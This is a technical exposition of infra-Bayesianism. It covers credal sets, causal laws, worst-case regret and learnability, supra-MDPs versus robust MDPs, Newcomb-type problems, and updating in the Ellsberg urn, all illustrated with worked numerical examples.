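A robust planner starts with an uncertainty set and plans for its worst member. A learner that doesn't know which set is right needs several candidates and a way to benefit from whichever are true. Infra-Bayesianism provides both, and its hypotheses need not be defined in terms of states or transitions. Kosoy and Alexander Appel presented it in 2020 as an answer to a weakness in Bayesian learning theory.

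### Why Bayesian guarantees need a true hypothesis

Each hypothesis of a Bayesian learner assigns a probability to every possible observation. The main guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the true environment is one of these hypotheses and has positive prior probability. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* cites a theorem of Blackwell and Dubins that, in this case, if the learner keeps following one policy, its predictions converge to the true probabilities under that policy. It may still be wrong about what would happen under other policies.

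Without realizability, the predictions may never settle. Suppose a learner assumes that a sequence of heads and tails comes from a coin with a fixed bias, and initially considers every bias equally likely. After $k$ heads in $n$ flips, it gives heads a probability of $(k+1)/(n+2)$ on the next flip. If the sequence strictly alternates, this converges to ½, the best approximation that a fixed bias allows. If the sequence is instead 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, the learner ends each run giving a probability of about ⅔ to the side that has just come up, and the next run consists entirely of the other side. After 31 flips with 21 heads, for example, it considers heads more likely for the first 11 of the next 32 flips, which are all tails. It likewise favors the wrong side for about the first third of every later run.

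A learner that acts can do much worse. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* describes a policy that chooses between an action with loss 0 and an action with loss 1. The policy takes the loss-1 action as long as the observations alternate 0, 1, 0, 1, and after the first deviation it takes the loss-0 action forever. If every hypothesis is a bandit, in which the observation depends only on the latest action and has a fixed distribution for each action, the pattern soon breaks. The policy then takes the loss-1 action fewer than three times on average under every hypothesis. But if the observations alternate forever, it loses 1 at every step. Low regret on every hypothesis in a class therefore gives no guarantee about environments outside the class.

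A larger class would cover these sequences, but the real world is too complex for any class a learner could use, because it contains the learner itself and perhaps even more complex agents. In an interview with Filan (2021), Kosoy argues that a Bayesian learner can only work with hypotheses simpler than itself. Such a learner is therefore certain from the start that the world has low computational complexity, which is false.

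A reader commenting on *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* questions whether the complexity of single hypotheses is the real obstacle. Suppose a function takes a graph and returns either the size of its largest clique (a set of nodes that are all connected) or the size of its largest independent set (a set with no connections). Both are hard to compute in general, but a learner can find out which one it faces by querying a complete graph on $n$ nodes, where the answers are $n$ and 1. A respondent accepts the point but considers such cases contrived, and finds it extremely implausible that a hypothesis class could meet the demands of realizability by being possible to write down, feasible to learn and broad enough to contain an exact description of the universe.

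One older way to weaken the assumption, discussed by Appel and Kosoy (2025) in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, is to add a term to the regret bound that grows with the distance between the real environment and the class. This typically requires a good approximation in every state, but realistic models often fail outside some region. Another is to use adversarial MDPs, which do not assume a fixed environment but are subject to the exponential lower bounds for hidden transitions.

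### Hypotheses that leave things open

A hypothesis can also describe one regularity of the world and nothing else. *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, by Diffractor (Appel's pen name) and Vanessa, gives the example that every other bit of a sequence is 0. The credal set for this hypothesis contains all distributions over infinite bit sequences that give probability 1 to every even-numbered bit being 0. The odd-numbered bits can be anything, including a sequence that no computer could generate. A Bayesian could average over the members of the set, but the average is a single distribution, so it assigns specific probabilities to the odd-numbered bits.

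Bayesian methods can sometimes learn such a regularity anyway. Solomonoff induction uses a prior over all computable sequences that favours simple ones. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* reports a 2011 theorem of Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane showing that Solomonoff induction's predictions for the even bits converge to 0, whatever the odd bits are. But Solomonoff induction is uncomputable, and the theorem does not settle what happens if each even bit is 0 only with some fixed probability below 1. The case for credal sets is therefore that they make such regularities easy to state and to prove things about. This is a weaker claim than saying that Bayesian learners always miss them.

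Sets of distributions have long been studied under the name of imprecise probability. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) traces them to Isaac Levi, who used them in 1980 to represent states of belief, and to Peter Walley's 1991 theory of lower previsions. A lower prevision is the highest price a person would pay for a gamble, which may be less than the lowest price they would sell it for.

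Gilboa and Schmeidler gave the worst-case decision rule an axiomatic basis in *Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (1989). Under their distinctive axiom, uncertainty aversion, a person who is indifferent between two bets likes an even mixture of them at least as much as either one. In the first section's example of a coin with uncertain bias, such a mixture lowered the worst-case expected loss from 0.6 to 0.5. They proved that someone who satisfies this axiom and several more conventional ones acts as if maximising the lowest expected utility over a closed convex set of distributions. Kosoy describes the main novelty of infra-Bayesianism as connecting imprecise probability with reinforcement learning theory.

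### Causal laws

Predicting bits doesn't involve any actions, so reinforcement learning needs a version in which the distribution depends on the policy. A history is now a finite sequence $a_1o_1\dots a_no_n$ of actions and observations, and a complete history ("destiny" in infra-Bayesian writing) goes on forever. A policy $\pi$ and an environment $\mu$ together produce a history with probability

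$$\mu^{\pi}(a_1o_1\dots a_no_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi(a_i\mid h_{i-1})\,\mu(o_i\mid h_{i-1},a_i),$$

where $h_{i-1}$ is the history before step $i$. These probabilities fix a unique distribution $\mu^\pi$ over complete histories.

Now let $\mathcal E$ be a set of environments. The causal law that it generates is the map

$$\Lambda(\pi)=\text{the smallest credal set containing }\{\mu^\pi:\mu\in\mathcal E\}.$$

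For the even-bits hypothesis, $\mathcal E$ contains an environment for each sequence whose even bits are all 0, and that environment outputs the sequence whatever the learner does. A supra-MDP specifies a law more compactly, by giving a credal set over next states for each state and action.

Diffractor and Vanessa explain why the hypothesis is the map $\Lambda$ and not the set $\mathcal E$. Suppose there are two actions and two observations, each labelled 0 and 1, and $\mathcal E$ contains one environment that always outputs 0 and another that always outputs 1. Adding a third environment that copies the action makes $\mathcal E$ larger, but a learner that always takes action 0 cannot tell it from the first, and a learner that always takes action 1 cannot tell it from the second. The law $\Lambda$ therefore stays the same, and adding the environment changes no decision.

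This argument assumes that policies are deterministic, as infra-Bayesian theory usually does. A learner can still randomize by choosing to use a random number generator and observing its output, but the generator is then part of the environment, and the hypothesis has to specify what the learner knows about it. Randomizing protects the learner as before if the generator is fair and nature cannot anticipate its output. The law can also allow for the possibility that the generator is biased or that another agent might read its output.

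### The decision rule

The learner picks a policy that minimises its worst-case expected loss,

$$\min_\pi\;\max_{m\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb E_m[L_\gamma],\qquad L_\gamma=(1-\gamma)\sum_{t\ge1}\gamma^{t-1}\ell_t.$$

The factor $1-\gamma$ keeps the total loss between 0 and 1. *Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves that the minimum and maximum exist. They exist mainly because decisions in the distant future have little effect on the total loss. If two policies agree for the first $t$ steps, their expected losses in any environment differ by at most $\gamma^t$. For $\gamma=0.9$, this bound is less than 0.01 after 44 steps.

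Suppose that before each bit, the learner can predict 0, predict 1 or abstain. The loss is 0 for a correct prediction, 1 for a wrong one and 0.4 for abstaining. Under the even-bits law, the best policy predicts 0 at even steps and abstains at odd ones, where any prediction could be wrong in the worst case. For $\gamma$ close to 1, the worst-case loss is about 0.2.

*What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* applies the rule to a bet against a better-informed agent. Two independent yes-or-no questions each have probability ½ of a yes answer. The opponent picks one question, and the learner may refuse to bet or bet on the answer, winning 1.1 if right and losing 1 if wrong. A Bayesian learner that considers the choice of question unrelated to the answers expects to gain 0.05 per bet. But whatever answers it plans to give, it is right about both questions with probability only ¼.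 In all other cases, an opponent that can predict the learner's answers picks a question the learner gets wrong, so the learner loses 0.475 per bet on average. An infra-Bayesian learner can leave the choice of question completely open. Its credal set then includes this unfavourable case, so it refuses to bet. A Bayesian learner could also refuse, but only with a prior that specifies how the choice of question depends on the answers.

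### Ambiguity within a law, a prior across laws

A learner usually has several laws to consider. Let $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$ be the law that the even bits are 0 and the odd ones arbitrary, and let $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$ be the reverse. An infra-Bayesian learner can have a prior $\zeta$ over laws, just as a Bayesian has a prior over environments. It takes the worst case within each law and then averages across laws:

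$$\min_\pi\;\sum_i\zeta(\Lambda_i)\max_{m\in\Lambda_i(\pi)}\mathbb E_m[L_\gamma].$$

Suppose that only the first bit matters, and that the prior assigns probability 0.3 to $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$, which leaves this bit unconstrained, and 0.7 to $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$, which fixes it at 0.

| Choice | Worst case under $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$ | Worst case under $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$ | Average under the prior | Worst case over both |
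|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 |
| Predict 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Abstain | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |

The learner predicts 0 with the prior, but abstains if it has no prior and treats both laws as a single ambiguous hypothesis. It also abstains if the prior is reversed, because predicting 0 then has an average worst-case loss of 0.7. A Bayesian with the reversed prior who models the open bit as a fair coin would predict 0, for an expected loss of $0.7\cdot0.5=0.35$.

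Kosoy points out that one can also combine the laws into a single credal set by taking every possible choice of one distribution from each law and averaging the chosen distributions with the prior weights. In the table, $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$ allows any probability $p$ that the first bit is 1, and $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$ allows only 0. The combined probability is $0.3p$, which ranges from 0 to 0.3, so the worst-case loss of predicting 0 is again 0.3. Without the prior, the combined set contains every probability from 0 to 1. Aryal and colleagues implement both ways of combining hypotheses, which they call classical and Knightian mixtures, and allow them to be nested in either order. "Knightian" describes uncertainty to which one has no basis for assigning probabilities.

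A prior over laws describes the learner's beliefs about which partial descriptions hold, so the learner can use one even if it expects the full truth to lie outside anything it can describe. One could start with a simplicity prior over detailed hypotheses that are too complex to use, and replace each hypothesis with a simpler law that it satisfies. The prior also determines how much regret under each law counts, and it makes sense to give complex laws less weight because they usually take longer to learn.

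### Regret and what a learner can achieve

The regret of a policy under a law is its worst-case expected loss minus the smallest that any policy achieves:

$$\mathrm{Reg}(\pi,\Lambda)=\max_{m\in\Lambda(\pi)}\mathbb E_m[L_\gamma]-\min_{\pi'}\max_{m\in\Lambda(\pi')}\mathbb E_m[L_\gamma].$$

This is a form of minimax-value regret, which Appel and Kosoy also use for repeated decisions.

A class of laws is learnable if there is a family of policies $\pi_\gamma$, one for each discount factor $\gamma$, whose regret under every law in the class goes to zero as $\gamma$ goes to 1. As $\gamma$ grows, a fixed number of early mistakes matters less.

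The class containing $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$ and $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$ is learnable. The learner can predict 0 at even steps until an even bit turns out to be 1, abstain at even steps from then on, and treat odd steps in the same way. If $\Lambda_{\text{even}}$ is true, the learner makes no mistakes at even steps and at most one at odd steps. That mistake is 0.6 worse than abstaining, so the regret is at most $0.6(1-\gamma)$. The same bound holds under $\Lambda_{\text{odd}}$.

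The learner does not have to work out which law is true. If all the bits are 0, both laws are true and no observation can rule out either, but this learner loses nothing. Appel and Kosoy note that, in general, a learner with low regret under every law does at least about as well as the best guarantee of any true law. This replaces realizability with a weaker requirement, that at least one law in the class allows the true environment. A law that allows everything is always true, but in the bit game it guarantees only the 0.4 that comes from always abstaining.

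*Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* gives an example of the middle ground. Suppose a bit is 1 if its position is square-free (not divisible by 4, 9, 25 or any other square above 1), and 0 otherwise. No model with finitely many states generates this sequence, but a simple law describes part of it. Bits at positions divisible by 4 or 9 are 0, and the rest are arbitrary. In the bit game, a learner that knows this law abstains at the other two thirds of positions and has an average loss of 0.267. Adding the multiples of 25 lowers the loss to 0.256. About 61% of positions are square-free, and the laws leave those bits open, so adding more squares can never lower the loss below about 0.243, whereas a learner that knew the whole pattern would have zero loss.

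### Traps

Some classes are not learnable because of traps, which are mistakes that a learner cannot undo. In the heaven-and-hell example from the first section, every policy has regret of about ½ or more in one of the two environments, however close $\gamma$ is to 1. A single environment is also a law, so the same problem arises in infra-Bayesianism.

Learnability depends on whether the uncertainty is within a single law or between laws. If a single law contains both environments and the learner cannot randomize, either first action has a worst-case loss close to 1. The minimax loss is also close to 1, so every policy has almost no regret, and the class consisting of this one law is learnable. The trap is as dangerous as before, but regret is no longer measured against a policy that knows which action leads to heaven.

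Traps cannot arise in a bandit, where each action affects only the next observation. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* shows that every class of infra-bandits, which assign a fixed credal set of observations to each action, is learnable. The learner usually plays the action with the lowest average loss so far, and tries the others less and less often. If the best action under a true law has a worst-case expected loss of $v$, its observed average will eventually be at most about $v$, whatever nature does. Nature can make the learner prefer a different action only by keeping that action's average at least as low, and the learner switches once that average rises above $v$. The same work also cites Kosoy's result that classes of laws with finitely many hidden states are learnable if the learner can always get from any state to any other, however nature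 behaves.

*Proof Section to an Introduction to Credal Sets and Infra-Bayes Learnability* proves that if a countable class is learnable and the prior gives every law a positive probability, then the policies that minimise the prior-weighted worst-case loss learn the class.

1. Some family of policies has vanishing regret under each law. A finite number of laws carries almost all of the prior, and regret is at most 1 under the rest, so this family's average regret under the prior also vanishes.
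2. The benchmark for each law doesn't depend on the learner's policy, so minimising average worst-case loss is the same as minimising average regret. The optimal policies therefore do at least as well as that family.
3. The average is at least $\zeta(\Lambda)$ times the regret under $\Lambda$. If the average is 0.001 and a law has a prior of 0.01, the regret under that law is at most 0.1. As the average goes to zero, so does the regret under every law.

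### From credal sets to infradistributions

Credal sets are enough for choosing a whole policy in advance. For a learner that wants to revise its beliefs along the way, Appel and Kosoy introduced a more general object, the infradistribution, so that it would not abandon a good plan after an observation. Its members are a-measures (short for affine measures). Each consists of a probability distribution $\mu$, a scale $\lambda\ge0$ and an offset $b\ge0$, and assigns to a loss function $f$ the value

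$$\lambda\,\mathbb E_\mu[f]+b.$$

The worst-case expectation is the largest such value over the set. A credal set is the special case in which every $\lambda$ is 1 and every $b$ is 0. Aryal and colleagues work with rewards and take the smallest value instead. They also give a normalisation condition, which requires the constant 0 to have expectation 0 and the constant 1 to have expectation 1.

Before normalisation, the scale is the probability of the learner's observations under a distribution, and the offset is the expected loss from the cases that did not occur. Suppose the observations had probability 0.5 under each of two distributions. Under $\mu_1$, the expected loss from here on is 0.8 and the offset is 0.1, for a value of $0.5\cdot0.8+0.1=0.5$. Under $\mu_2$, the expected loss is 0.4 and the offset is 0.4, for a value of $0.5\cdot0.4+0.4=0.6$. The worst case is therefore $\mu_2$,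 although a learner that ignored the offsets would take $\mu_1$ to be the worst case.

An equivalent definition, which Kosoy considers more elegant, drops the set and describes only the expectations. Expectations under an ordinary distribution are linear, so the expectation of an average of two losses is the average of their expectations. An infradistribution only has to be monotone and, when stated in losses, convex, which means that the worst-case expectation of an average of two losses is at most the average of their worst-case expectations. For example, the mixed bet on the coin of uncertain bias has a lower worst-case expected loss than either bet alone.

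## How rectangular uncertainty sets and credal sets correspond

The supra-MDP connects robust planning with infra-Bayesianism. Like an MDP, it has states, a starting state, actions, a loss $L(s,a)$ and a discount factor $\gamma$, but its kernel $T$ gives each state and action a credal set $T(s,a)$ of distributions over the next state. Setting $\mathcal U_{s,a}=T(s,a)$ turns a supra-MDP into an (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP. The same equation turns any (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP into a supra-MDP if its local sets $\mathcal U_{s,a}$ are closed and convex. The tiger problem is an example of both.

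Requiring convexity does not affect planning, since taking convex hulls leaves worst-case expectations unchanged. The two models still differ in their assumptions about what nature does, and this difference becomes important once we treat them as hypotheses about the world.

### From local credal sets to a causal law

A copolicy $\sigma$ describes one way for nature to behave. After each history $h$ and action $a$, it picks a distribution

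$$\sigma(h,a)\in T(s,a),$$

where $s$ is the last state in $h$. If the learner observes the state, a copolicy is already an environment, because it gives a distribution over the next observation for every history and action. The set of all copolicies is therefore a set of environments, and it generates a causal law $\Lambda$. Appel and Kosoy use the same condition for repeated decisions. They call an environment consistent with a model if, after every history, its distribution lies in the set that the model gives for the latest decision.

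The credal set $T(s,a)$ depends only on the current state and action, but a copolicy may use the whole history to choose from it. In the tiger problem, one copolicy sets the extinction risk of an unmanaged year to 0.2 if the group managed the population the year before, and to 0.08 otherwise. No kernel on the two states "extinct" and "surviving" can represent this copolicy. In the basic robust MDP, where nature picks one kernel and keeps it, the risk would be the same in every unmanaged year.

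The supra-MDP has many more members than the robust MDP with the same local sets, but the two have the same minimax value over an infinite discounted run because nature gains nothing in that setting by varying its choices. The additional members matter when a learner tests whether a hypothesis is true. If the extinction risk drifts between 0.08 and 0.2, the supra-MDP is a true hypothesis, but the hypothesis that the risk is constant within that range is false.

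Even when the observation is not the state, a supra-MDP generates a law if the learner can compute the current state from past actions and observations. For example, if the law is that every even-numbered bit is 0, the state can consist of the latest bit and the parity of its position, since the latest bit alone does not determine what can come next. $T$ contains every distribution over the next bit if that bit's position is odd, and only the distribution that gives 0 with certainty if it is even. If the learner also predicts the bits, the state must also record the latest prediction, and the learner incurs the loss for it one step late, because $L$ depends only on the current state and action.

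### Planning in a supra-MDP

Over a run of $N$ steps without discounting, the smallest worst-case loss from state $s$ at step $n$ is

$$C_n(s)=\min_a\Big[L(s,a)+\max_{\theta\in T(s,a)}\sum_{s'}\theta(s')\,C_{n+1}(s')\Big],\qquad C_N(s)=\min_a L(s,a).$$

Suppose the three-step machine turns faulty with a probability between 0.4 and 0.7 when it runs, instead of exactly 0.5. At the last step, the values are 0 for a working machine and 0.6 for a faulty one. At step 2, running a working machine has a worst-case loss of $0.7\cdot0.6=0.42$, and repairing a faulty one has a loss of 0.8. At step 1, a working machine has a worst-case loss of $0.7\cdot0.8+0.3\cdot0.42\approx0.69$, compared with 0.55 when the probability is exactly 0.5. The best policy is the same as before.

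The recursion must include the immediate loss $L(s,a)$ at every step. Otherwise it would count only the loss at step 3. Repairs at steps 1 and 2 would then add nothing to the total loss, and the planner would repair a machine that works.

The recursion gives the exact value when nature can choose a new kernel at each step, as copolicies allow. If nature had to keep one kernel, the value over a finite run could be lower.

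One can also read the recursion as a game in which the learner and nature take turns. Grand-Clément constructs this game by adding a state for each pair $(s,a)$. The learner chooses an action at $s$, and nature chooses a distribution from the local set at $(s,a)$. Each step of the robust MDP takes two turns, so the discount factor per turn is $\sqrt\gamma$. Players of such games normally see each other's past moves, but a learner in a robust MDP sees only the resulting states, not the distributions nature chose. This makes no difference for discounted planning, because both players have optimal strategies that do not depend on the past.

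### Mixing environments and mixing kernels

A causal law is convex at the level of complete histories, and a local set is convex at the level of single steps. Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and a fair coin toss decides which before the first attempt. The probability of two successes in a row is

$$\tfrac12\cdot0.2^2+\tfrac12\cdot0.8^2=0.34.$$

Averaging the two kernels instead gives a success chance of 0.5 on each attempt, so the probability of two successes is only 0.25. The probability is higher without averaging because the first success is evidence for the kernel with the higher success chance. It raises that kernel's probability from 0.5 to 0.8, so the second attempt succeeds with probability $0.8\cdot0.8+0.2\cdot0.2=0.68$, and both succeed with probability $0.5\cdot0.68=0.34$.

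A program that mixes environments must therefore track the evidence. Aryal and colleagues store a mixture as a list of success chances and their weights, along with the numbers of attempts and successes so far. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) describes how a problem that is not Markov in its natural variable can be Markov in a statistic of the history. Here, the probability that the success chance is 0.8 is such a statistic.

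If the local set is the whole interval $[0.2,0.8]$, the mixture is a copolicy. It uses 0.5 for the first attempt, then 0.68 after a success or 0.32 after a failure. The same argument works for any supra-MDP. After each history, a mixture of copolicies gives a weighted average of their next-state distributions, and this average lies in $T(s,a)$ because that credal set is convex, so taking the convex hull when forming $\Lambda(\pi)$ adds no new behaviour.

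The two kinds of mixing differ when several steps share one unknown probability. Suppose the learner makes two attempts and loses 1 if exactly one succeeds.

| What nature may do | Worst-case expected loss |
|---|---|
| Keep the success chance at 0.2 or at 0.8, or draw one of these at the start | 0.32 |
| Keep it at any value from 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.50 |
| Choose any value from 0.2 to 0.8 before each attempt | 0.80 |

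The law generated by the two fixed environments gives an expected loss of 0.32. Drawing one of them at random doesn't raise this, since expected loss is linear in the distribution over complete histories. When the same success chance $p$ applies twice, the expected loss is $2p(1-p)$, which is not linear in $p$ and peaks at $p=0.5$. A supra-MDP gives 0.8, because nature can lower the chance after a success and raise it after a failure. This is far too pessimistic for someone who believes that there is one fixed but unknown success chance.

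### Merging states

Copolicies with memory also let us simplify a large MDP without losing its guarantees. Suppose a robot tries to reach a goal, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.3 if the floor is wet and 0.6 if it is dry. The robot can't tell which, and the floor doesn't change. We can merge the wet and dry states into one, where each attempt succeeds with a probability anywhere in $[0.3,0.6]$.

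In general, let $c$ map each original state to its merged state. For a merged state $\tilde s$ and an action $a$, take the next-state distributions of all the original states that $c$ sends to $\tilde s$, add up the probabilities of next states that $c$ merges, and form the convex hull:

$$\tilde T(\tilde s,a)=\text{the convex hull of }\{c_*P(\cdot\mid s,a): c(s)=\tilde s\},$$

where $c_*$ stands for the adding up. If there are finitely many original states, $\tilde T(\tilde s,a)$ is a polytope with at most one corner for each state merged into $\tilde s$, so nature's inner problem only requires checking those corners.

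The merged process is usually not Markov. If wet and dry floors are equally likely at the start, the first attempt succeeds with probability 0.45. Each failure is evidence that the floor is wet, so the second attempt succeeds with probability 0.41, the third with 0.37 and the fourth with 0.35. The success probability depends on how often the robot has failed, even though the merged state is the same each time.

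But they all lie between 0.3 and 0.6. The true process is therefore a copolicy of the merged supra-MDP, so any bound that holds against all copolicies still holds for it. An ordinary MDP on the merged states would need a single success probability. With 0.45, for instance, its predicted loss would be too low whenever the floor was wet.

Suppose the robot loses 1 per attempt until it reaches the goal, with $\gamma=0.9$. If it keeps trying with a constant success chance $p$, its expected loss is $1/(1-0.9(1-p))$. This is 2.70 on a wet floor and 1.56 on a dry one, or 2.13 on average if both floors are equally likely. The merged model guarantees only that the expected loss is at most 2.70. If another route had a guaranteed total loss of 2.4, a robust planner would choose it, even though trying repeatedly has a lower average loss. Part of this caution comes from treating the probabilities as unknown.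 Merging can add more, because it also allows behaviour that the original MDP excludes, such as a floor that turns from wet to dry and back.

If merged states have different losses for the same action, the merged state can use the highest loss, which keeps the bound valid but makes it looser. The bound also does not measure how much better the learner could do if it distinguished the original states.

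### Laws that need hidden states

Causal laws can link what happens after one history to what would have happened after another, but supra-MDPs can't, because a copolicy chooses separately after every history. Suppose the learner sees the result of a fair coin toss and then goes left or right at the fork. Before the toss, nature has decided which way leads to the good state, with loss 0, and the other way leads to the bad state, with loss 1. Nature's two options give two environments, which generate a causal law.

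The policy that goes left on heads and right on tails has an expected loss of ½ in both environments, so its worst-case expected loss under the law is also ½. In a supra-MDP, nature would move after seeing the coin and the action, so it could send the learner to the bad state after both "heads, left" and "tails, right", which gives a loss of 1. Adding information to the state does not prevent this, because the copolicy can already depend on the full history. Removing the bad state from one of the local sets would prevent it, but would also exclude one of the two original environments.

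Hiding part of the state solves this problem. In a partially observed supra-MDP, the learner sees only an observation that depends on the state, and a credal set describes the initial state. In the fork example, the hidden part specifies which way is good. The initial credal set contains every distribution over the two possibilities, and there is no ambiguity after that. Nature must therefore commit before the coin toss, so the worst-case expected loss is ½ again.

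Every causal law $\Lambda$ has a representation of this kind:

1. Let $\mathcal E$ contain every environment $\mu$ that is compatible with the law, meaning that $\mu^\pi\in\Lambda(\pi)$ for every policy $\pi$.
2. Let each state be a pair $(\mu,h)$ of an environment and a history. The learner observes only the last observation in $h$.
3. Let the initial credal set contain every distribution over pairs of an environment in $\mathcal E$ and the empty history.
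4. From $(\mu,h)$, after action $a$, draw an observation $o$ from $\mu(h,a)$ and move to $(\mu,hao)$.

All the ambiguity is in the third step, where nature picks an environment. The copolicies of this process generate the original law. Conversely, every partially observed supra-MDP generates a causal law through its copolicies, so the two formalisms can express the same hypotheses.

This equivalence does little to help compute a policy. With two actions and two observations, there are $4^{10}$ histories of length ten, or about a million, and each state pairs one of these with an environment from a set that is often infinite. Planning with hidden states takes a lot of computation even without ambiguity. The standard method replaces the hidden state with the learner's belief, a probability distribution over states. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* points out that the result is an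 MDP with the same optimal value but a continuum of states, so one can't run dynamic programming on it directly.

Laws generated by very few environments can also be hard to plan for. Grand-Clément notes that finding the policy with the best worst case over two arbitrary kernels is NP-hard. Those two kernels generate a causal law, but the supra-MDP built from their local sets lets nature combine parts of both. The supra-MDP is easy to plan for but can be much too pessimistic, as at the fork.

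### Worlds that react to the policy

In all the examples so far, nature responds to the learner's past actions. In Newcomb's problem, a standard puzzle in decision theory, a predictor responds to the learner's future choice. A transparent box holds a small prize, and an opaque box may hold a large one. The learner takes either the opaque box or both. Before the learner chooses, the predictor puts the large prize in the opaque box if it expects the learner to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

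Aryal and colleagues use prizes of 1 and 10. Dividing the total by 11 and subtracting it from 1 gives these losses:

| | Opaque box full | Opaque box empty |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the opaque box | 0.09 | 1 |
| Takes both | 0 | 0.91 |

If the predictor is always right, taking one box has a loss of 0.09 and taking both has a loss of 0.91. An ordinary MDP can reproduce these losses by treating the contents of the box as a result of the action. This model gets the order of events wrong, but that does no harm as long as the learner can't see the contents before choosing.

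In the transparent version of the problem, the learner looks into both boxes before choosing. The predictor fills the large box if the learner would take only that box on seeing it full. What the learner sees therefore depends on an action it takes later or, if the large box is empty, on an action it never takes. A kernel can't express this dependence, because it determines the next state from the current state and an action already taken.

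If a robust MDP leaves the contents of the large box unspecified, nature makes it empty whatever the policy, and the best response is to take both boxes for a loss of 0.91. The Bellman recursion fails for a related reason. It compares the actions in each state separately, and taking both boxes has the lower loss whether the large box is full (0 instead of 0.09) or empty (0.91 instead of 1). But a learner that would take both boxes on seeing the large box full never sees it full. Planning has to compare whole policies, and the best one takes only the large box when it is full, for a loss of 0.09.

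Infra-Bayesian theory can represent this dependence directly by giving each policy its own set of possible outcomes. Aryal and colleagues' program evaluates each candidate policy on its own set. *Belief Functions and Decision Theory* develops the general theory of these maps from policies to sets, using sets of a-measures instead of credal sets.

The same work also shows how to obtain policy dependence from a set of ordinary environments. Each environment has one predicted policy built in and behaves as the predictor would if the learner followed that policy. If the learner acts differently, it receives a special observation called Nirvana, which counts as infinite reward, or a loss of $-\infty$. Nature chooses the environment that maximizes the learner's loss, so it avoids environments whose prediction the learner would violate. In the original Newcomb's problem, this leaves nature with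 the environment that correctly predicted the learner's choice, so the learner's loss is 0.09 if it takes one box and 0.91 if it takes both.

The transparent version needs an extra step. Nature can pick an environment that predicts "takes both on seeing a full box" and show the learner an empty box. A learner that would have taken only the full box then can't prove the prediction wrong. It can if the predictor sometimes fills the box by mistake. Because proving the prediction wrong earns infinite reward, any positive probability of a mistake is enough to ensure that nature won't pick this environment. The theory can treat this probability as arbitrarily small.

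A finite reward would be mathematically simpler, but it does not always deter nature from predicting wrongly. Suppose the transparent problem repeats, the predictor mistakenly fills the box in 1% of the rounds in which it would otherwise leave it empty, and Nirvana means a loss of 0 forever. A wrong prediction in one round raises the learner's loss by about 0.82. With probability 0.01, it also ends all later losses, which would have totalled about $0.09/(1-\gamma)$. Nature therefore predicts correctly only if $1/(1-\gamma)$ is above about 900, so the learner must care about roughly the next 900 rounds. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* treats the original, transparent and noisy versions with partially observed supra-MDPs and objects more general than credal sets.

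### Known sets, unknown sets and the comparison in full

A robust planner knows its uncertainty set, while an infra-Bayesian learner usually has several candidate laws. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (2026) draws the same distinction between smoothed online learning and its own setting, robust bandits. In smoothed online learning, an adversary may use any distribution that is not too concentrated relative to a reference distribution. These distributions form a credal set that the learner knows, whereas the learner in a robust bandit has to learn its credal set.

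The table compares the basic robust MDP, in which nature keeps one kernel, with a supra-MDP whose states the learner observes, and with causal laws in general.

| | (s,a)-rectangular robust MDP | Supra-MDP | Causal law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members of the set | kernels | copolicies | environments of any kind |
| Independence of nature's choices | across states and actions | across histories and actions | not required |
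| Nature's memory | none | whole history | whole history, if the environments use it |
| Order of moves | nature picks a kernel before play | nature picks a distribution after each action | nature picks an environment before play |
| Is the set known? | yes | usually one of several hypotheses | usually one of several hypotheses |
| Benchmark | minimax value of the set | minimax value of each true hypothesis | minimax value of each true hypothesis |
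| Cost of planning for one set | polynomial for fixed $\gamma$ if nature's inner problem is easy | the same | NP-hard even for some laws generated by two MDPs |

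## Updating on observations without reversing plans

The planners in the previous sections choose a whole policy before the first observation. A learner could instead condition its hypotheses on each observation and choose again at every step. With a single distribution, both approaches lead to the same actions. A plan's expected loss is then a sum of contributions from separate branches, and Bayes' rule only rescales the branch that occurred, so the plan that was best in advance is still best after each observation. This property is called dynamic consistency. Worst-case planning over a set of distributions can lack it, because the distribution that is worst for the plan as a whole may not be the worst for the branch that occurs.

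### The urn

The standard example builds on a paradox that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others that are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. A ball drawn at random is red with probability $\tfrac13$, black with probability $x$ and yellow with probability $\tfrac23-x$, where $x$ can be anything from 0 to $\tfrac23$. The learner is then told whether the ball is yellow. The learner wins if it is, and otherwise must bet on red or black and wins if the bet is correct.

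Chances of winning are easier to follow here than losses. If the loss is 0 for winning and 1 for not winning, a guaranteed $\tfrac23$ chance of winning is the same as a worst-case expected loss of $\tfrac13$.

| | Plan: bet on red | Plan: bet on black |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning, in advance | $1-x$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| Guarantee, in advance | $\tfrac13$ | $\tfrac23$ |
| Chance of winning after "not yellow" | $\tfrac13/(\tfrac13+x)$ | $x/(\tfrac13+x)$ |
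| Guarantee after "not yellow" | $\tfrac13$ | 0 |

In advance, black is the better plan, because a shortage of black balls means more yellow ones and the learner wins on both. After "not yellow", a learner that conditions each distribution separately has to consider $x=0$, where black cannot win. It therefore switches to red. (If it could toss a private coin to choose the colour, it would do that instead, for a guarantee of $\tfrac12$, which also departs from the plan.)

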